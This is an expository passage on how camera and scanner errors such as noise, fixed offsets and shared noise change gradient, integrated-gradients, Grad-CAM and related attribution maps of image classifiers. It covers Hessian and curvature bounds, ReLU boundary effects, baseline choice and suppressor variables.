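Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a similar factor for predictions. They compared the shortest error that changes an image's label with the shortest one that does so within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. They call the restricted case semi-random noise, which is purely random when $m = 1$. If the boundary between classes is nearly flat, the restricted error has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long. For $m = d/100$ the predicted factor is 10, and the lengths measured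 on four image classifiers were on average 4 to 10% above the prediction. The proof uses the result that a random unit vector, projected onto any fixed $m$-dimensional subspace, has a squared length of about $m/d$. For the same reason, white noise mostly lies outside the sensitive directions of $H$.

Near a flat boundary, only one direction leads straight to another class, so purely random noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest label-changing error to change the label. For the image above, that factor is 388. For a gradient map with 100 sensitive directions, the corresponding factor for changing the map is only 39, because noise along any of those directions can change it. This may be one reason why ordinary noise can change a map when it is still far too weak to change a label.

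The value of 100 is an assumption, though. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) computed the eigenvalues for a ResNet-18 network with 3,072 input values and found that only a few were large when averaged over 100 test images. They studied the Hessian of the training loss, not of the class score, so their result supports a small $k$ only indirectly. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the same formula works with $k = \sum_i \lambda_i^2/\lambda_{\max}^2$. For example, a network with one eigenvalue of 10 and 300 eigenvalues of 1 has an effective $k$ of 4, even though 301 directions affect its map.

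The effect of a fixed sensor pattern depends on its direction relative to the eigenvectors of $H$. A pattern orthogonal to every sensitive direction leaves the map unchanged, while one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes it as much as any error of the same length can. A dark pattern that looks like random specks will probably act much like white noise of equal length, except that averaging more exposures does not reduce it. Vignetting and the MRI bias field are smooth, so there is no reason to treat their directions as random.

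The Hessian also differs from image to image, so adding the same pattern $b$ to two patients' scans shifts their maps differently. One therefore cannot correct the maps by subtracting a fixed "error map", the way one subtracts a dark frame from an image.

It is easy to calculate the shift if the pattern is known. The full Hessian of the 224 × 224 image would have nearly 23 billion entries, but $Hb$ requires only two gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the approximation

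$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

for any direction $z$ and a small step $h$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The same formula works for the score. A laboratory that has measured its camera's dark pattern can also compute the map with and without the pattern and compare the two directly.

### A bound from curvature

Geometry sets an upper limit on how much an input error can change an attribution map. All images with the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface. The more sharply the surface curves, the more the gradient's direction can change between neighbouring images.

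Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a theorem. They scale the gradient to length one, $h(x) = \nabla S(x)/\|\nabla S(x)\|$, and compare two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ that have the same score:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

In this formula, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks with softplus activations, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which are ReLUs with a rounded corner. A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. On a folded surface, the path can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look almost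 identical may have very different maps.

A sensor error usually changes the score a little, so the recorded image leaves the surface. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the condition that the score stay the same. If $H^*$ is the largest value that the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) takes anywhere, then

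$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le H^*\,\|\delta\| .$$

This inequality holds whether the error is noise, a fixed pattern or an attack, but it gives only an upper limit on the change in the map. With $k$ equal eigenvalues, the Frobenius norm is $\lambda\sqrt k$, which is $\sqrt k$ times the effect of the worst error. The bound exceeds the typical effect of white noise by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 388 in the running example. It is even looser if the Hessian is larger elsewhere than near the image. A small bound would ensure that the map changes little, but a large one is weak evidence of how much a particular camera changes it.

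### Networks with sharp corners

The Hessian rule has a serious limitation for the many image classifiers that use ReLU activations, because their class scores are piecewise linear. The space of images divides into regions, and within each region every ReLU stays on or stays off, so the score is a linear function. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) treats the class scores as linear at any given image and ignores the boundaries between regions, because they take up no volume. The Hessian of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the rule predicts that a small error has no effect on the map.

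An input error leaves the gradient map of a piecewise linear network unchanged unless it pushes the image across a boundary between linear regions. Take $S = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (0.52, 0.50) the map is (1, 0). If the sensor reads pixel 1 as 0.04 too low, the recorded image is (0.48, 0.50) and the map is (0, 1). All the importance has moved from pixel 1 to pixel 2, although the Hessian is zero at both images and the score has only fallen from 0.52 to 0.50.

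Noise can shift the average map of such a network even if the noise averages to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.04 in each pixel and no offset, the recorded image lands on the wrong side of the boundary in 36% of exposures. The average of many maps is therefore (0.64, 0.36) instead of (1, 0). A single map computed from the average of many exposures does approach (1, 0).

The jumps also change how the effect grows with the noise. Under the Hessian rule, the typical change in the map is proportional to the noise. In a large ReLU network, an error may cross many boundaries, and the number crossed should grow roughly in proportion to the noise. If the jumps are unrelated, their squares add up, so the typical change grows only with the square root of the noise. Averaging 16 exposures, which cuts the noise to a quarter, would then only halve the change in the map.

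Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, tested the scatter part of the rule directly. They wrote it for any attribution method as $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the map with respect to the input. When the map is the plain gradient of the score, $J$ is the score's Hessian. They added Gaussian noise of many strengths to MNIST handwritten digits and to a nine-feature table of car data, then compared the predicted and observed variance of the maps.

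For the plain gradient, the rule held on the car data as long as the noise was small. It predicted no variance, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero, and the researchers observed almost none. The rule failed on the digits, where the variance stopped falling once the noise was below a certain level. This plateau disappeared when the researchers removed the ReLUs, so they attribute it to the ReLUs. The plateau is still surprising, because sufficiently weak noise should stay within one linear region and have no effect. It could arise if the original image lay exactly on a boundary between regions, which is conceivable for digits on a uniform black background, but the researchers did not check this. The averages cover only ten samples from each dataset.

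The rule becomes useful for ReLU networks again if $H$ describes how the gradient changes over a distance similar to the size of the error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that a ReLU network's zero Hessian is a very local property, and that a larger finite step $h$ measures how the gradient varies in the surrounding neighbourhood. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a network with one ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of the same network with a softplus instead. Averaging maps over many noisy exposures similarly smooths the abrupt change in the ReLU's gradient.

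Practical evidence also suggests that the smoothed network is a good guide to the original. Ghorbani and colleagues designed their attacks using softplus functions in place of ReLUs to obtain non-zero second derivatives. The resulting images also changed the maps of the original ReLU network.

The output that a map explains matters too. The softmax is curved, so a map of a class's log-probability changes smoothly even within a region where the score is linear. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives the Hessian of the training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class, as approximately

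$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top ,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ lists the class probabilities. The matrix in the middle has at most one non-zero eigenvalue fewer than there are classes, so a ten-class network has at most nine sensitive directions in this approximation. The gradient of the loss is a combination of the same columns of $W$. One would therefore expect the direction that most disturbs this kind of map to overlap with the direction that most changes the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did find an overlap. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the direction of strongest curvature averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The near independence of map and prediction that Ghorbani and colleagues describe may thus be weaker for maps of the probability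 than for maps of the score.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along a path, $\bar g_i$, by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and an input error affects both factors. To first order,

$$\Delta IG_i \approx \delta_i\, \bar g_i + (x_i - x'_i)\sum_j \delta_j \int_0^1 \alpha\, H_{ij}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The term $\delta_i\,\bar g_i$ does not involve the Hessian. In a linear model, an input error leaves the plain gradient unchanged, but this term still changes the attribution of pixel $i$ by $w_i\delta_i$. The other term averages the Hessian along the path, with more weight on points near the image than on points near the baseline.

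This extra term explains another result of Chiaburu and colleagues. On the car data, the plain gradient of their ReLU network hardly varied, but gradient times input and integrated gradients varied about as much as the first-order rule predicted. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how much the output changes, followed the rule on both datasets. It compares outputs instead of slopes, and the output of a ReLU network has no jumps.

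Integrated gradients can be less sensitive to input error than the plain gradient. For $S = x_1x_2$ with a black baseline, each pixel receives half the score. The offset that reversed the gradient map changes the attributions only from (0.13, 0.13) to (0.12, 0.12), so the two pixels stay equal. But for $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the straight line from black to the image stays on one side of the boundary $x_1 = x_2$, so averaging gradients along it doesn't help, and the same offset changes the map from (0.52, 0) to (0, 0.50). Real networks have bias parameters, so the path usually crosses many boundaries and the method averages gradients from several regions.

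Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared the two methods for the one-layer model $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the largest absolute values of $g'$ and $g''$. Their upper limits on the change in the map are

$$G_2\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(G_1\|w\| + \tfrac12\, G_2\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\|\delta\|$$

for the plain gradient and integrated gradients respectively. Averaging along the path produces the factor of one half. The distance to the baseline can more than cancel this gain, because the limit grows as the image gets brighter relative to a black baseline. Since the two methods also produce numbers on different scales, the limits do not settle which one is steadier in practice.

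In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much input noise changes the attribution maps of a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, or about 6 grey levels out of 255, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the maps before and after. A correlation of 1 means that the values of the two maps rise and fall in exact proportion. The average was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.91 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients scores higher than the plain gradient partly because it multiplies by pixel values, which are nearly the same in the clean and noisy images and so make the two maps more alike. Gradient times input does the same multiplication without averaging along a path, and this alone raises the correlation by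 0.12 of the 0.21 difference between the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

In Grad-CAM, an error can change both the feature maps $A^k$ and their weights $\alpha_k$. Before the final ReLU, the change is approximately

$$\sum_k \big(\alpha_k\, \Delta A^k + \Delta\alpha_k\, A^k\big).$$

In Grad-CAM, the feature maps vary continuously with the image, and they can change even where the Hessian of the score is zero. The weights are averages of gradients, so they can jump when a later ReLU switches on or off. In a network such as ResNet, however, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the last feature maps. The gradient of the score with respect to each of these maps is then the same for every image, so the weights do not change ($\Delta\alpha_k = 0$) and the Grad-CAM map cannot jump.

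Continuous changes in a Grad-CAM map can still be large, but the map's coarse grid limits how much fine detail they can show. With 14 × 14 cells over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Independent noise in neighbouring pixels tends to cancel as the layers combine their values, though a trained filter may respond strongly to fine patterns and pass some of the noise on. An uneven background or a change in contrast has the same sign over a whole cell, so its effects do not cancel in this way. Grad-CAM is therefore likely to be less sensitive to pixel noise than the plain gradient is, but it has no comparable protection against errors that vary slowly across the image.

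## When a changed map is wrong and when it is right

The calculations above predict how much a map will change, but a changed map is not necessarily wrong. Sometimes the error shifts only the numbers that represent the scene, and the network still computes the same function of the scene. If the map changes anyway, the change is an artefact of the attribution method. In other cases the error alters what the network responds to, and an unchanged map would be misleading.

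### An offset that the network has absorbed

Take a linear network with the score $S = x_1 + 2x_2$ and an image of (3, 1). Gradient times input gives contributions of (3, 2), which add up to the score of 5. Now suppose that the camera adds 2 to pixel 2 in every image, during training as well as in use. A network with the same weights can cancel the offset by lowering its bias parameter by $2 \times 2 = 4$:

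$$S' = x_1 + 2x_2 - 4 .$$

The recorded image is (3, 3) and the score is $3 + 6 - 4 = 5$, as before. The two networks give the same score for every scene, and the plain gradient is (1, 2) for both. But gradient times input now gives (3, 6), so pixel 2 now ranks above pixel 1.

These contributions add up to 9 instead of 5 because the bias parameter contributes the remaining −4. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out that input attributions can decompose a score exactly only in a network without bias parameters.

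Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives (3, 6). These contributions sum to 9, as completeness requires, since the baseline scores −4 and the image scores 5. But this camera records black as (0, 2), so a reading of zero in pixel 2 would require a scene darker than black. If the baseline moves with the offset to (0, 2), the contributions are $1 \times (3-0) = 3$ and $2 \times (3-2) = 2$, the same as before the offset.

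Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, set up the same situation with a deep network. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to match. It had the same weights, but each first-layer bias parameter $b$ became $b - w \cdot m$, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights and $m$ is the shift. Each neuron therefore received the same total as before:

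$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b .$$

Both networks gave identical outputs and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give identical maps too. They call this requirement input invariance, meaning that a map should be only as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the network is.

The plain gradient met the requirement, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods that trace a signal back through the layers. Methods that divide the score among the pixels had mixed results. Another test used a shift that differs from pixel to pixel, in the pattern of a checkered box.

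| Method | Map after the uniform shift | Map after the checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

The black baseline passed the uniform test because the researchers defined it as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which fell from 0 to −1 along with the images. A single lowest value cannot match a shift that varies across the image. PatternAttribution computes its reference point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the inputs doesn't affect covariance.

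Finally, Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift to make the map of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. They divided the desired attributions by the gradient, subtracted the image and limited the result to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Every method in the table except PatternAttribution then produced a map with a visible cat.

### The same problem in a camera

Kindermans and colleagues present the shift as a preprocessing step, not a sensor error, but an uncorrected black level also adds a constant to every pixel. If a laboratory trains a network on images whose black level is 5 grey levels too high and then keeps using the same camera and settings, the network can compensate through its bias parameters. Gradient times input will still add 5 times the gradient to each pixel's attribution. A completely black pixel should get zero attribution, but it will look important if its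 gradient is large. A fixed dark pattern differs from pixel to pixel, so it has the same effect as the checkered box.

A dark frame would be a suitable baseline here because it shifts with the offset everywhere, even where the offset is uneven. This is exact only before the tone curve is applied. The curve makes the offset vary with brightness, so a bias parameter can no longer cancel it.

Preprocessing often removes the problem before it reaches the network. Many laboratories subtract the average training image from every input, which removes the fixed offset because the average contains it too. Subtracting one average per colour channel removes a uniform offset but leaves any pattern that varies across pixels. Kindermans and colleagues agree that the right normalisation would let many of the methods pass, but warn that it would not cover every transformation.

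Their experiment also differs from practice because they adjusted the second network by hand instead of training it on shifted images. Ordinary training would probably produce somewhat different weights, which could change even the plain gradient. The experiment shows that a method can produce a false change when the network's response is exactly the same, but it did not measure how large such changes are between two networks trained separately.

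### The dispute over baselines

Defenders of integrated gradients reply that the test shifts the image but not the zero baseline. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and called the fixed baseline unfair. Moving the baseline by the same amount restored the original map.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, include affine scale invariance among their axioms, which means that attributions should stay the same if someone changes the units or zero point of a feature and adjusts the model, the image and the baseline to match. A model that uses temperature should give it the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved that the cost-sharing method behind integrated gradients has this property. It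 holds for a shift $m$ because the difference between image and baseline stays the same, $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, and the adjusted network has the same gradient at each point of the shifted path as the original network had at the matching point of the original path.

The argument holds for any $m$, uniform or not. Tan nevertheless reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the map even though the baseline was shifted with it. To explain this, Tan plots the network's uncertainty about images whose pixels all have the same value, and shows that a cross-shaped shift distorts the curve. But the shifted baseline contains a cross, so it is not on that curve. If the bias parameters cancel the shift exactly, the map cannot change, so Tan's result may come from a detail of the set-up.

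A user who knows the offset can correct for it by moving the baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder when the offset is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a near-zero score. Checking for this would have exposed the fault in the linear example, where the zero image scores −4, but it doesn't lead to a unique replacement. The image (4, 0) also scores zero, and using it as the baseline gives contributions of (−1, 6). Tan proposes searching for the image that leaves the network most uncertain between classes. This baseline changes automatically with the network's bias parameters, but several images may leave the network equally uncertain.

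We cannot tell from the network alone whether a changed map is right or wrong. The formula $x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$ might describe a network that has learned to subtract an offset of 2 in pixel 2, or one trained with a perfect camera whose score is positive only when the weighted brightness exceeds 4. In the second case, black is (0, 0), and (3, 6) is the correct comparison with black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every baseline carries assumptions. For a camera, one of those assumptions is the value it records in the dark.

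Another response is to keep (3, 6) and list the bias parameter's −4 beside it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) extends this approach to all the bias parameters of a deep network, so that the terms add up to the output. Listing the −4 makes the explanation complete, but it doesn't show that the −4 cancels an offset in pixel 2.

In medical imaging, even a truly black image may be a poor baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that a low score for a disease does not mean an image meaningfully represents the absence of that disease. The baseline should also be a plausible scan that resembles the patient's own, such as an image of the same organ without the lesion. If this baseline also contains the scanner's offset, the offset cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the patient's scan.

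Random error can also produce artefacts in methods that use the training data. Sundararajan and Najmi studied a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The method reveals a record's features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages the credit over all orders. This version calculates the expected output from the training records that match the revealed values exactly. With a tiny amount of noise in the data, no two records match. The first feature revealed then identifies the record and gets all the credit, so every feature has the same attribution after averaging. In their example, a linear model of diabetes, all ten features get equal attributions even though seven have no influence on the prediction.

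### When the network's response has changed

Suppose instead that the linear network was trained on images from a camera without an offset, and the hospital replaces that camera with one that adds 2 to pixel 2. The bias parameter is still zero, so the recorded image (3, 3) gets a score of 9. Gradient times input gives (3, 6) again, and this time the map is right, because the network processes the offset as it would process light. Pixel 2 does contribute 6 to the score, and a map that stayed at (3, 2) would hide the error that the offset causes.

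Ghorbani and colleagues also conclude that a map's vulnerability to their attacks does not prove that the attribution method is broken, because the fragility lies in the network. The plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one, but the sensitivity itself differs between them. In the earlier example, $S = x_1x_2$, the score is more sensitive to pixel 1 at the true image and to pixel 2 at the recorded one.

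This defends the method, but it is little help to a clinician choosing a biopsy site, who wants to know about the liver rather than the network's slope at one noisy image of it.

Tests of stability often assume that two similar images with the same label should have similar maps. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that a network can reach the same label in different ways. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and slightly moved some of the test points. All the moved points kept their label, but the hidden layer represented some of them much like points of the other class. The researchers argue that explanations should differ where the network's behaviour differs, so they divide the relative change in the map by the change in the hidden layer or in the output scores, and not only by the change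 in the input.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use the network's output to decide which images to compare in the first place. Two images $x$ and $\tilde x$ count as similar if

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho ,$$

where $c$ is the class predicted for $x$. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average L2 distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. Lower values mean more stable maps.

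Adding noise to an image is a poor way to find similar images in this sense. In their example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to ±0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to ±0.06. With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, it labeled only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly, although all of them stayed close to the original. These figures seem to come from copies of a single CIFAR-10 image, which may lie unusually close to a class boundary, so they are not an error rate for the network, let alone for a camera.

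Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network instead of adding noise. One part of the network produces images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of the one under study, and additional penalties control the class and its score. Each image needs its own generator, which takes 46 seconds to train for CIFAR-10 and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

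Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. The well-trained network was 83.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on the X-rays, while the badly trained one was 56.9% and 76.5% accurate. An older measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the attribution methods differently depending on the network. For example, it placed integrated gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it tests the attribution method and not the network.

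The order may also stay constant because the definition uses plain L2 distance and does not divide by the size of the map. A method that produced numbers ten times smaller would therefore look ten times more stable, in good and bad networks alike. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes to avoid this problem.

The condition on the scores is also loose in practice. The example images use $\delta = 5$. If one class score falls by 5 and the others stay the same, the odds of that class are divided by about 148. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\delta$ because they relied on the generator to preserve the label. With $\delta$ this high, their condition is not much stricter than the old requirement that the label stay the same.

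Even a strict condition would not guarantee that the network behaves the same way. For $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the images (0.52, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.52) have the same score, but the first score depends on pixel 1 and the second on pixel 2. The gradient maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both correct, but the measure would penalise the gradient for the difference between them. A method that gave each pixel half the credit would appear perfectly stable. The measure also cannot detect the artefact of an absorbed offset, which appears only when one compares two networks.

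### Stability and faithfulness

A method that gives every image the same map is perfectly stable but uninformative, and real methods show signs of a similar conflict between stability and fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a reference value and correlating the drop in the score with the pixels' total attribution. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. The researchers ask whether networks impose a trade-off between the two.

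Part of this result may come from the fidelity measure. In the linear example without an offset, setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting pixel 2 to zero lowers it by 2. Gradient times input, (3, 2), matches both drops exactly. The plain gradient, (1, 2), ranks the pixels in the wrong order, although it correctly gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the score. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so a test based on removing pixels puts it at a disadvantage whether or not averaging has made it less faithful.

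Tests of this kind also depend on the replacement value. Nielsen and colleagues point out that networks have not learned to handle the abrupt contrasts created by removing pixels, and that the choice of value can change accuracy drastically. They found that deleting the most important pixels and inserting them into a blank image gave contradictory results for the same maps. An absorbed offset adds to the problem because zero no longer represents black. Contradictory results also occur beyond pixel removal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes several accepted measures of faithfulness that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

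*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which deals with interpretability in general, argues that robust interpretations should lead towards faithful ones, though it accepts that the relation may depend on the criterion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a narrower claim, citing a mathematical result by Yeh and colleagues. Under certain conditions, smoothing a map makes it more stable without increasing its infidelity, which they define as the average squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change.

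The function $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how this can happen. The table gives the infidelity of three maps when the perturbation is independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 in each pixel.

| Map | Image (0.52, 0.50) | Image (0.90, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00088 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged over the noise | 0.00046 | 0 |
| Constant map (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00052 | 0.00080 |

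Averaging roughly halves the infidelity near the boundary, because noise of this size often makes pixel 2 the larger one. It also makes the map more stable. An error of −0.04 in pixel 1 reverses the plain gradient but only moves the averaged map from (0.64, 0.36) to (0.36, 0.64). The constant map does almost as well at this image, but it fails at (0.90, 0.10), where only pixel 1 matters.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies the real conflict as one between faithfulness at a single image and faithfulness averaged over its neighbourhood. At exactly (0.52, 0.50), a tiny change in pixel 2 has no effect on the score, so the plain gradient correctly gives it zero. The averaged map describes how the score varies across the images that a noisy sensor might have recorded of the same scene. This is arguably more useful to a clinician with one noisy scan, provided the added noise resembles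 the scanner's.

Averaging does not correct for an offset that the network has absorbed. In the constant-shift experiment, SmoothGrad had the same weakness as the method it averaged, so its maps changed when it averaged gradient times input or integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

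## Instrument errors learned during training

Errors in the training images can change the explanation map of an image that has no error. For example, the network may learn bias parameters that cancel an offset in the training images. Errors can also change the weights it learns. If two pixels share the same noise, the network may learn to use one to subtract the noise from the other. If one scanner took most of the pictures of a disease, the network may learn to recognise the scanner.

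### Pixels that cancel noise

Suppose pixel 1 records a signal $s$ that separates two classes, plus noise $d$, while pixel 2 records only the same noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear weights are (1, −1). The plain gradient map then gives the two pixels equal importance, although pixel 2 on its own carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such a variable, which improves the prediction only when combined with another, a suppressor.

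In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example to warn brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain function. The shared noise might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. Non-zero weights on both sensors prove only that at least one of them contains the signal. A surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

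In an imaging system, the shared noise has to vary from image to image, because a bias parameter can cancel fixed-pattern noise. The correlated noise left by demosaicing meets this requirement, and so may the MRI bias field, which differs between patients. A network might learn to cancel the field by comparing a lesion with the healthy tissue beside it.

Noise is usually only partly shared. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best linear weights for this case. The signal in pixel 1 is +1 or −1, the noise in the two pixels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and its correlation is $c$. Then

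$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} .$$

If the two pixels have equal noise and a correlation of 0.5, which simple demosaicing produces, pixel 2 gets half as much weight as pixel 1. Using pixel 2 makes the network more accurate. If $s_1 = 1$, a classifier that uses only pixel 1 is right 84% of the time. Adding pixel 2 raises accuracy to 88% for a correlation of 0.5 and to 99% for a correlation of 0.9.

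Pixel 2 can even rank above pixel 1. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels has standard deviations of about 1.01 and 0.39 and a correlation of −0.77. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the second channel, which has no signal, gets twice the weight of the first. Its noise is weaker, so the classifier has to amplify it to cancel the noise in the first channel.

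If the hospital later buys a noiseless scanner and keeps the old linear classifier, the gradient map will still mark pixel 2.

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights with the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's output. They call the result an activation pattern. For a single output it is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, the first example gives

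$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so pixel 2 gets zero. The calculation needs a sample of images as well as the classifier.

### How attribution methods treat suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested a range of attribution methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, so any importance assigned to the right half was a false positive. A shared noise pattern occupied the upper left and upper right corners, and weaker correlated noise covered the whole image. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

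At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but many of the maps still marked the upper right corner. These included maps from the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP (an approximation of the Shapley value) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one image. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal was free of the shared noise pattern.

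The researchers scored each map by the probability that it ranks a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one, which is 0.5 for a random map. LIME levelled off at about 0.6. The activation pattern came close to 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the same idea layer by layer in a neural network.

The 2023 formulas explain these results. The table gives the importance of pixel 2 for the best linear classifier, where $\alpha$ is the weight of pixel 1.

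| Method | Importance of pixel 2 |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $-\alpha c\, s_1/s_2$ |
| SHAP, treating pixels as independent | $-\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | $-\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\,(x_2 - x_2')$ |
| Pixel flipping | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 |

The entry for integrated gradients follows from the method's definition. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared pixel values instead, but they reach the same conclusion, that pixel 2 gets some importance. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between pixels also fails to give pixel 2 zero importance.

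Pixel flipping is a pixel-removal test of faithfulness. Removing pixel 2 makes the predictions worse, so the test would penalise the activation pattern for leaving that pixel out.

Training-set statistics seem to dominate the maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produce. In the 2021 experiments, their maps of single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images themselves. Success on linear problems also does not guarantee success on deep networks, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) has since introduced non-linear image benchmarks with suppressors to test this.

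### Right about the model, wrong about the object

The gradient map of the (1, −1) classifier is arguably correct, because the score falls by one if pixel 2's value rises by one level and pixel 1's stays the same. The mistake is to interpret the map as describing the object, as if something at pixel 2 indicated disease.

In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish features that influence a model from features statistically related to the label, and agree that knowing which features influence the model may help with debugging. But they object that the two pixels share noise, so they cannot vary independently in real images. When $d$ rises by one, both readings rise and the score does not change.

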